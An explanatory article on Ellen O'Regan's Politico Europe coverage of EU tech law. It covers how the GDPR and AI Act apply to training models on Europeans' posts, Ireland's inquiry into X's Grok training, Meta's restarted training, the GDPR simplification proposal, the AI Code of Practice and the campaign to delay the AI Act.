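# Ellen O'Regan's Politico Europe reporting on EU AI and data protection rules

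## Ellen O'Regan's beat and the two laws behind it

Ellen O'Regan covers technology for Politico Europe, the Brussels-based European edition of the American news organisation Politico. She reports mainly on privacy, data protection and the rules for artificial intelligence. These subjects overlapped in 2025, when the European Union was phasing in the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, which had been in force since August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, was also preparing to propose changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. A company that trains a chatbot on Europeans' data and offers it in Europe has to comply with both laws.

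Three articles from that year are firmly hers:

- April 2025: O'Regan's *Europe's GDPR privacy law is headed for red tape bonfire within 'weeks'*, on the Commission's plan to cut back the GDPR.
- 11 April 2025: O'Regan's *Ireland probes Musk's X for feeding Europeans' data to its AI model Grok*, on an Irish inquiry into the social media platform X. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which lists the piece under her name, also shows the date 14 April.
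- November 2025: a report on leaked Commission plans to loosen the GDPR for AI companies. Nusca (2025), in *Will the EU relax privacy regulations to boost AI growth?*, summarised it for Fortune as a Politico report, without naming its author.

Colleagues wrote much of Politico's reporting on the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits Pieter Haeck with the story on failed talks to delay the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) credits Haeck and Mathieu Pollet with a story on the EU's search for an international agreement on AI security. The second story is on Politico Pro, the paid service that carries much of Politico's policy coverage, so O'Regan's full output is probably larger than three articles.

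### The AI Act as first adopted

The AI Act is modelled on the EU's product safety rules, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. Under those rules, a manufacturer of lifts or toys has to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, and inspectors can later order it off the market. The AI Act applies the same approach to AI systems and sorts them into tiers by how risky their uses are.

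The Act's top tier covers practices it bans outright, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring employees' or pupils' emotions at work or school. The next tier covers high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applicants, grading students, deciding who gets credit or identifying people by their bodies. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices or machines. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, build in human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. A lighter tier has only transparency requirements. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a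 machine. None of these rules apply to most other software, such as spam filters.

General-purpose AI models fit badly into such a scheme. The same model can power both a recipe assistant and a tool that screens job applicants, so its maker cannot know in advance which tier will apply. The legislators gave makers of these models a separate set of duties, which apply whatever anyone later builds on the models.

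Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
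- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary. They lose that exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk from the most capable models that could spread across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

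Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Both articles give little detail on method. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how to implement the duties, according to Marcelin and Apraxine's (2025) briefing for the European Parliament, *The European Union's AI code of practice*.

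The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of it applied on that day. The original timetable ran over three years:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty to make sure staff who work with AI understand it |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
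| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products; deadline for models on sale before August 2025 to comply |

Amendments in force by the end of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk dates to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while member states designate the authorities that police most systems on their own markets. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also describes this division of enforcement. A national regulator therefore oversees a hospital's diagnostic tool or a recruiter's screening software. As an exception under the original Act, the AI Office can also supervise a system when the same company makes the underlying model, as with a developer's own chatbot.

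The AI Office can demand documents from a model provider and run its own evaluations. The Commission can order changes or take a model off the market, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model can lodge a complaint about its provider with the office, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk.

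Under the original timetable, model providers had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches until August 2026. Much of the lobbying over the Act took place before or during that one-year gap. By November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### When personal data trains a model

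The GDPR is the older and broader of the two laws. *Explaining GDPR* (Rijo, 2026) summarises it as setting out when an organisation may process information about an identified or identifiable person, and what that person can then demand. It has no chapter on AI, but it covers AI training because collecting text, storing it and training a model on it all count as processing. Information remains personal data even if the person it concerns posted it publicly.

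Every use of personal data needs a legal ground, and Article 6 of the GDPR lists six. Three of them cover legal obligations, emergencies and public tasks, and rarely help a company that trains a commercial model. A fourth covers data use that is necessary for a contract with the person. It also fits poorly, because a social network can show someone's posts to friends without training a model on them. In practice the argument is about the other two, consent and legitimate interest.

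Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person can withdraw it at any time. A company that relied on consent would have to ask each user first and could not use data from anyone who didn't answer. Withdrawal is also hard to carry out after training, because a developer has no simple way to find and delete one person's contribution to a model.

Under legitimate interest, a company may use a person's data without asking for consent, provided that the person's rights don't outweigh its interest. The person has a right to object. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the choice between consent and legitimate interest largely decides how much data it gets.

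Because it was uncertain whether AI training could rest on legitimate interest, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. The Board answered in December 2024 that it can, if the training passes what heise's *Suspected GDPR violations* calls a three-stage test. The company must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. It must then show that it needs the personal data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work. The final stage weighs the company's interest against the rights of the people concerned, considering what they could reasonably expect, where the data came from and whether the company offered safeguards such as an opt-out. The opinion left national authorities considerable leeway, as Euronews noted at the time, so a company could not tell from it whether its own training was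 lawful.

Special category data raises a harder problem. Article 9 prohibits the use of data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless one of a few exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public", but not legitimate interest. Anyone who gathers text in bulk will gather some of this material. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a block and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. The Board recalled that ruling in its 2024 opinion but otherwise did not address special category data. On a literal reading, a developer could pass the three-stage test and still break the law.

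These rules remain in place. Member state governments agreed their position on amending the GDPR only in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), and negotiations with the Parliament follow.

### Why so many cases go to Dublin

Each EU member state has its own privacy regulator, so a company active in all of them could in theory face 27 investigations into the same conduct. To avoid this, the GDPR makes the regulator in the country of the company's main EU establishment the lead authority, which runs the case for everyone. Meta and X both have their European bases in Dublin, so their lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data* explains that this is why the DPC is handling the Grok inquiry.

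The regulator leading a case must give the other regulators concerned a chance to object before it adopts a decision. In its *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited*, the Data Protection Commission investigated the company's transfers of European users' data to China, sent a draft decision to the other regulators in February 2025, received no objections and adopted the final decision on 30 April. If another regulator had objected and the two had failed to agree, the European Data Protection Board would have settled the dispute with a binding decision.

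The arrangement still gives one national office great influence over how the GDPR applies to the largest platforms, because it chooses what to investigate and writes the first draft of each decision. When a new commissioner, Sweeney, was about to join the DPC, PYMNTS reported renewed concern about how close the regulator was to the technology companies it oversees.

### One post under both laws

The Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry into Grok is meant to determine whether it was lawful to use personal data for training when that data came from publicly accessible posts by users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Such data could include a 2016 post on X in which a woman in Lyon wrote, under her own name, "My brother starts chemotherapy on Monday," if the post entered a large language model's training set years later.

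Under the GDPR, the post is personal data about both the woman and her brother, because anyone who knows the family can identify them. Nobody asked them for consent, so the company will probably rely on legitimate interest. Building a chatbot can qualify as an interest. Necessity is more open to dispute, because the company would have to explain why it could not have trained on less text or removed the names. In the balancing test, it helps the company that the post was public, but the woman had no reason to expect such a use when she wrote it in 2016. It would also matter whether the company told her about its plans and gave her a working way to refuse.

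The brother has a stronger case. The post concerns his health, so Article 9 applies, and it was his sister, not he, who made the information public. If he has no account on X, he can't use an opt-out in the settings. Unless the company filtered the post out, it is hard to see which exception would cover using it.

The woman could complain to the French regulator, which would pass a case about X to the DPC in Dublin. If the DPC found the training unlawful, it could fine the company up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Under the Board's opinion, a regulator might also order a company to delete the dataset, or even the model, if a milder remedy would not work.

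Almost none of this matters under the AI Act. The AI Office would check whether the provider had published its summary of training content, but the summary describes sources and types of data in general terms, so the woman could learn that posts on X went into the model but not whether hers did. The office would also check for a copyright policy, but her one sentence about her brother is probably not original enough for that to concern her. For a model above the computing threshold, it would also look at testing, incidents and security. A provider could meet all these duties with the post still in the training set, and the Act expressly leaves the GDPR untouched.

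The two laws overlap later, when somebody puts the model to use. If a recruitment firm builds a tool on it to rank applicants, that tool is a high-risk system, and its provider must document it and pass a conformity assessment. The employer who buys it handles applicants' personal data and will normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The AI Act directs the employer to use the provider's documentation for that assessment. Because of overlaps like this, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, concludes that the EU's digital laws are well targeted individually but create significant complexity together. The complaint is weaker for training, where a developer's main obstacle is the GDPR, which a delay to the AI Act would not remove.

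## The spring 2025 reports on Grok and the GDPR

### Meta and X in 2024

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train a large language model on posts that adults in Europe had made public on Facebook and Instagram. It did not plan to ask for their consent. The DPC raised concerns, and in June the privacy campaign group noyb filed complaints and called on authorities in eleven countries to act. Meta paused the plan on 14 June.

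In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the DPC attributed the pause to its own talks with the company. Noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, attributed it to the complaints, as The Irish Times reported in *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request*. He also pointed out that Meta had not changed its privacy policy, so the pause was not legally binding. Meta said that regulators had known of the plan since March, and that without European posts it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience". Schrems replied that Meta could launch whenever it liked if it asked for consent.

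X had already begun using Europeans' public posts on 7 May 2024 to train Grok, the family of models from Elon Musk's company xAI that powers the chatbot on X. On 8 August the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order suspending this use of personal data, the first time it had used its power to seek such an order. The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, agreed that the matter was urgent. In remarks that the DPC (2024) later published, she noted that X had introduced extra safeguards only months after the processing began, and even then not for all users at once.

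X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). In September X made that undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case. The undertaking protected about twelve weeks of data, but no judge had ruled on whether a company may train a model on its users' posts.

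### What the European Data Protection Board added

On the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion. It was handling complaints about several companies' AI training and wanted regulators across Europe to take the same position. The Board's opinion, issued in December 2024, left national regulators to apply the three-stage test for legitimate interest case by case.

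The last stage of that test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB's factors for judging this include whether the data was public, where the company got it, the person's relationship with the company, and whether people know their data is online. If the test goes against the company, safeguards such as an easier way to object can still change the result.

The Board also said that the GDPR stops applying to a finished model only if the model is anonymous, meaning it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in the training data from the model or extract their data by querying it. A developer can't avoid the GDPR just by arguing that a model contains numerical weights rather than personal data. Regulators have to check each model separately. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model is not anonymous, using it may be unlawful too, so an inquiry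 into past training can threaten a product already on the market.

### The Grok inquiry

In *Ireland probes Musk's X for feeding Europeans' data to its AI model*, O'Regan (2025) reported on 11 April that the DPC had opened an investigation into how X had used personal data in public posts to train Grok. The regulator would examine whether X had complied with the GDPR, including its rules on lawfulness and transparency. X did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

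Her account matches the announcement that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) made the same day, which gives more detail. The inquiry concerns X Internet Unlimited Company, X's Irish subsidiary, not xAI, and covers only the Grok training data that the subsidiary controlled. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* adds a third issue, purpose limitation, which bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The principle is awkward for X because people wrote their posts for other people to read, not to train AI models.

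O'Regan wrote that X had agreed in 2024 to suspend the use of EU citizens' data to train its AI models. This was broader than the undertaking the DPC described, which covered the posts that X had processed between May and August 2024. X could therefore have kept its promise and still trained Grok on other European posts, which helps explain why the DPC needed a new inquiry.

The Associated Press (2025) reported that the GDPR's maximum fine for severe violations is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's annual revenue. The higher of the two applies. Irish fines can come close to such sums. Later that month, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for its transfers of data to China and ordered it to suspend them. TikTok has appealed.

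O'Regan also wrote that the investigation was likely to increase tensions between the EU and the United States over Europe's technology rules, and described Musk as President Trump's right-hand man. The prediction was her own assessment, and the DPC's statement does not mention these tensions. BNN Bloomberg's *Irish watchdog to probe Musk's X over data use for AI tool* (2025) also predicted that the inquiry would add to them. Musk left his government role at the end of May and soon fell out with Trump, so the personal link behind the prediction did not last long.

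The inquiry has moved slowly. By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of questions, but the DPC was still gathering information and does not appear to have announced a decision since. The DPC still has to write a draft decision and submit it to the other European regulators. A company can also go to court before the process ends. In a case about a request that a user made to Meta in 2018, the DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court two months later.

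In February 2026 the DPC opened a second inquiry into X, about sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently made with Grok and published on the platform (Data Protection Commission, 2026). This inquiry does not concern whether X could train Grok on posts.

### The plan to cut back the GDPR

On 3 April 2025, a week before the Grok story, O'Regan reported that the Commission would propose cutting back the GDPR "in the next couple of weeks". The proposal was part of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's effort to reduce the time and money companies spend complying with EU law, so that they could keep up with rivals in the United States and China. The Commission had already proposed simpler rules on sustainability reporting and access to EU investment.

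O'Regan cited two supporters of change. Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, said privacy was necessary but "we don't need to regulate in a stupid way". Her view mattered more because Denmark would chair the member states' negotiations in the second half of 2025. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had singled out the GDPR and the AI Act as hampering innovation in his September 2024 report on Europe's economy.

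Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR, had already confirmed on 13 March that the Commission was considering simplifying the law for smaller businesses, as Inside Privacy reported in *European Commission confirms plans to simplify GDPR*. In April, O'Regan added how soon the proposal would come, and she was right about the Commission's plan. The Commission had scheduled the proposal for 16 April, according to The Journal, an Irish news site, and then postponed it until 21 May.

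The proposal was much smaller than the "red tape bonfire" in her headline. Its main change to the GDPR concerned Article 30, which requires an organisation to keep a written record of why it uses personal data, whose data it uses, who receives the data and, where possible, how long it keeps them. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees already had an exemption, as the law firm CMS explains in *European Commission proposes GDPR simplification for small mid-cap enterprises*. But the exemption does not apply if the processing is more than occasional, poses a risk to people or involves special category data. Even a small shop processes staff data every month to pay wages, so in practice few organisations are fully exempt.

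The Commission proposed two changes to this exemption:

| | GDPR in force in May 2025 | Commission proposal, 21 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Fewer than 250 employees | Fewer than 750 employees |
| When an organisation below the limit must still keep records | If processing is regular, poses a risk or involves special category data | If processing is likely to pose a high risk |

A furniture maker with 300 employees would no longer have to document its payroll and customer lists, but a company of 40 people that built health profiles for advertisers would probably still have to keep records because of the risk.

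The higher limit came from a new category of company, the "small mid-cap", which must have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of no more than €150 million or assets of no more than €129 million. The EU's limits for a medium-sized enterprise are lower, at 250 employees and €50 million in turnover, as Arthur Cox notes in *Proposed changes to the GDPR under Omnibus IV* (2025). The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the extension of certain mitigating measures* (2025) summarises the package, which also eased rules on batteries, financial prospectuses and fluorinated gases.

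The proposal did not change the legal grounds for using data, the right to object or the ban on using special category data, so it would not have affected the arguments over training Grok or Meta's models. The Commission left those questions for a broader set of amendments in November 2025.

Opponents objected more to reopening the law than to the change in Article 30. Two days before the proposal, more than 120 organisations signed a letter coordinated by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. Statewatch's *EU business deregulation plans will undermine data protection rights* (2025) reports that they feared the changes could "roll back key accountability safeguards". A practical argument in their favour is that a company that keeps no record of how it uses data will find it harder to notice that some of those uses are high-risk, and a regulator will have less to inspect.

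Europe's data protection authorities were more relaxed. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave the plan preliminary support in a joint letter, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They asked the Commission to keep the law's duties tied to risk, whatever a company's size. The proposal kept a risk test, so the fear of a general rollback is hard to justify from its text alone. The letter's warning about what might follow a first reopening was stronger, given what the Commission proposed that November.

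Even this limited change took more than a year to negotiate. Members of the European Parliament wanted to go further by setting the limit for small mid-caps at 1,000 employees (JD Supra, *ECON Adopts Report On Mitigating Measures For Small Mid-Cap Enterprises*). Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EP reaches provisional agreement on simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies*, 2026), and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 26 June (Council of the EU, *Omnibus IV*, 2026). At the time of the deal, Parliament and the Council still had to approve it formally (The Brussels Times, *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*, 2026).

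### Meta's restart

On the day the Commission published its proposal, the DPC cleared the way for Meta to begin the AI training it had put on hold eleven months earlier. Meta had revised its plan after the Board's opinion, and the DPC had consulted the other European regulators and made recommendations. Training would begin on 27 May 2025.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed in response. Meta notified all users, gave them more time before training began, and made the objection form easier to use and available inside its apps. It told users that they could also keep posts out of the training data by switching them from public to private. It added measures to remove identifying details and to filter the datasets and the model's output. It also updated its written assessments of the risks and of its legitimate interest. The DPC required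 a report on how well these measures worked, due in October 2025.

Most of these measures make it easier to opt out, but none requires Meta to get consent first, as noyb had wanted since 2024. The difference is large in practice because most people never change a default setting.

Noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025 and threatened a collective action, arguing that Meta had no legitimate interest that could replace consent. The first court ruling came in a case brought by another group, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training began. It provisionally found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and that no milder means would have worked as well. The ruling was a win for Meta, but the court made it in urgent proceedings,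 without the full examination of a main trial.

The DPC did not declare the training lawful. It wrote that applying the GDPR to this technology "remains complex" and kept its full powers to act later. Still, Meta was allowed to train its model while X faced an inquiry, although both companies wanted to use public posts and neither planned to ask for consent. The clearest difference is that Meta brought its plan to the regulator first and changed it when asked, whereas the DPC had to take X to court after the fact. The inquiry has not yet established whether X's training was any less lawful than Meta's.

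### The DPC under three commissioners

In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, joined the DPC as its third commissioner. Critics already thought the regulator too close to the companies it supervises. Politico reported that the panel that selected her included a lawyer with ties to large technology companies.

Sweeney's appointment cannot explain how the DPC treated Meta that spring, because the DPC's two commissioners at the time were Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland, who also decided to investigate X. The appointment matters more for the Grok inquiry, since Sweeney will be in office when it reaches the decision stage.

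The DPC has kept negotiating with companies during that inquiry. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information that Grok Bot, X's AI agent that carries out tasks for a user, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a Politico report that EconoTimes relayed in *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

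Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read once users connected their email or chat accounts. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that these companies had promised not to. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) does not name them, but it states that training on private communications breaks the GDPR. The DPC has avoided taking such a firm legal position on public posts. Someone who writes to a friend usually doesn't know that the friend's agent is reading the messages, and so has no chance to object. The DPC also has commitments from several companies on special category data and is still in talks about it.

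## The Code of Practice and the calls for delay, 2024 to autumn 2025

While the DPC was dealing with Meta and X over training data, AI developers were negotiating with the Commission's AI Office over the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from 2 August 2025. Companies wanted to influence the Code of Practice, which would spell out those duties, and many also wanted the Commission to postpone parts of the Act. Politico covered these events, but no known article on the Code, its signatories, the lobbying or the AI Office carries Ellen O'Regan's byline.

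### Thirteen experts and three drafts

The AI Act provides for such a code and set a deadline of 2 May 2025, as *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, among them Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They worked in four groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the risks of the most advanced models. About 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, could contribute through meetings and workshops. The experts produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

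Fortune (2025) compared the three drafts and found that the experts had loosened the requirements on discrimination and threats to democracy. The final text partly reversed this:

| Version | Treatment of discrimination and threats to democracy |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale disinformation and large-scale discrimination are systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, and large-scale discrimination are systemic risks |
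| Third draft, March 2025 | Providers may choose whether to consider risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Providers must look for risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not among the four risks they must always assess |

On 25 March 2025, current and former lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, objecting to the third draft. They argued that the Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports them, because it includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. A company could therefore have followed the third draft exactly and still broken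 the law. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act and the letter's first signatory, told Fortune that American pressure might have played a part in the change. After meeting the AI Office's staff, he was optimistic that they would reverse it.

Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed large technology companies for weakening the Code. According to their investigation, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, American companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers, while 350 civil society, academic and European business organisations had less access and learned little about what happened in the workshops. Google, by contrast, had complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

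The share of American companies is weak evidence of undue influence, since most large model providers are American. The secrecy is a better complaint, because the other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard. The Commission said everyone had an equal chance to take part, and Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had watered down the Code. The third draft was weaker than the second on discrimination and democracy, but that alone does not prove that companies caused the change.

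The experts missed the May deadline after the Commission extended the consultation at the request of several participants. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, said that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

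### What the Code asks and what it offers

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form about its model. The form covers training data, licences, energy use and computing power, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Companies that build on the model can also request information they need to understand its limits or to comply with the Act themselves, and the provider must answer within 14 days. A firm turning the model into recruitment software, for example, could ask about known weaknesses before putting its own high-risk system through a conformity assessment. Under the copyright chapter, a provider commits to a policy that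 follows EU copyright law and to measures that make its model less likely to reproduce protected works.

The safety and security chapter is the longest. It requires a developer to write a framework that explains how it manages systemic risks and what level of risk it would accept. Before releasing a new model, the developer then has to:

- identify the systemic risks the model could pose, always including four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation;
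- test the model for these risks, normally with the help of outside evaluators, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- compare the results with the limits it set in advance, and add safeguards if the risk is too high;
- send the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Setting limits in advance makes them harder to relax when a release date is close, but a developer can still choose lax limits from the start. Outsiders may not notice, because a developer has to publish summaries of its reports and framework only if its model may be riskier than comparable models already available in the EU.

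A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The United States government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, since companies can lawfully refuse, but the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines does put pressure on them to sign.

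### Who signed

Companies can sign at any time, although the Commission asked those with models already on the market to do so before 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 full signatories. An older copy of the list had 28. Eight little-known names, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, have since disappeared from it, and AI Studio Delta has joined.

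OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed in full, as did two of Europe's best-known developers, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. Before the member states approved the Code, OpenAI had said it would sign. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

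Mistral joined other companies in calling for a two-year delay to the Act, and within about two weeks it announced that it would sign the Code of Practice. The two positions are compatible, because a company that wants a later deadline may still choose the easiest way to comply if the deadline holds.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The company must still comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but has to demonstrate its compliance by other means. Its Grok models are also the subject of the Irish inquiry into training data, so regulators could question how xAI collects and documents that data under both laws.

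Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". His reasons were that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

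The second reason has some basis, because Article 55 requires a company to test its most powerful models but does not mention outside evaluators, whom the Code normally requires. The argument about legal uncertainty is weaker, since a company that stays outside the Code has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Meta could also have signed only some chapters, as xAI did. The Commission had already confirmed that option when Meta announced its decision, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

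Signing did not necessarily make companies more open. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including in the training data summary the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Most of the large Western developers had signed by then, so the complaint probably covered signatories as well as Meta. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

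### The campaign to stop the clock

The Code's lateness helped those who wanted to delay the Act itself. Their slogan, "stop the clock", came from a short law the EU passed in spring 2025 to postpone some of its rules on companies' sustainability reporting. That law changed only the dates. Poland, then chairing the member states' meetings, proposed the same method for digital laws, including the AI Act's enforcement provisions, according to Pinsent Masons (2025).

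Ministers discussed the idea in Luxembourg on 6 June. Virkkunen told them that the EU should keep open the option of delaying parts of the Act if standards and guidelines came late. Andrews also reports, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, that Jan Kavalirek, the Czech deputy industry minister, wanted a two-year delay for everything that did not yet apply, while Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but not deregulation. López Águeda said the task was "synchronizing our clocks" rather than stopping one. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that Germany was open to an extension.

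Later that month, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to join the campaign. On 23 June, Haeck (2025) reported in Politico's *Swedish PM calls for a pause of the EU's AI rules* that Kristersson wanted to halt the rollout. Kristersson told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect "without there being common standards", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. His office confirmed to Privacy Daily that he would raise the matter with other EU leaders that week (*Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, 2025).

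CCIA wrote to the Commission on 5 June that the August deadline for general-purpose models left too little time. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reports that on 1 July a group of European technology executives, founders and investors sent a letter citing Kristersson and asking for a pause until the law was clear.

A letter two days later carried more weight because some of Europe's largest companies signed it. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) reports 44 signatories, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas, though other outlets put the number at nearly 50. Most of them mainly use AI rather than develop general-purpose models. The signatories used the subject line "Stop the Clock" and asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, as RCR Wireless' *Major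 European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* reports.

On 4 July, the Commission rejected the calls for delay. "There is no stop the clock", its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, adding that there was no grace period or pause either. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) shows that this refusal applied only to the deadlines in the law as it stood. Another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the digital simplification package that the Commission planned for the end of the year.

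The Commission could also have done little about the August deadline by then. It cannot change a law's dates on its own, and Parliament and the member states had needed about seven weeks to pass the sustainability postponement, even though they treated it as urgent. A proposal made in early July would have come too late for the general-purpose rules, but there was still more than a year to postpone those for high-risk systems.

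### Would a delay have been justified?

The main argument for delay was that companies did not know exactly what the law required. The Act states that a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into technical specifications, and a company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, a maker of recruitment software has to decide for itself how much testing is enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

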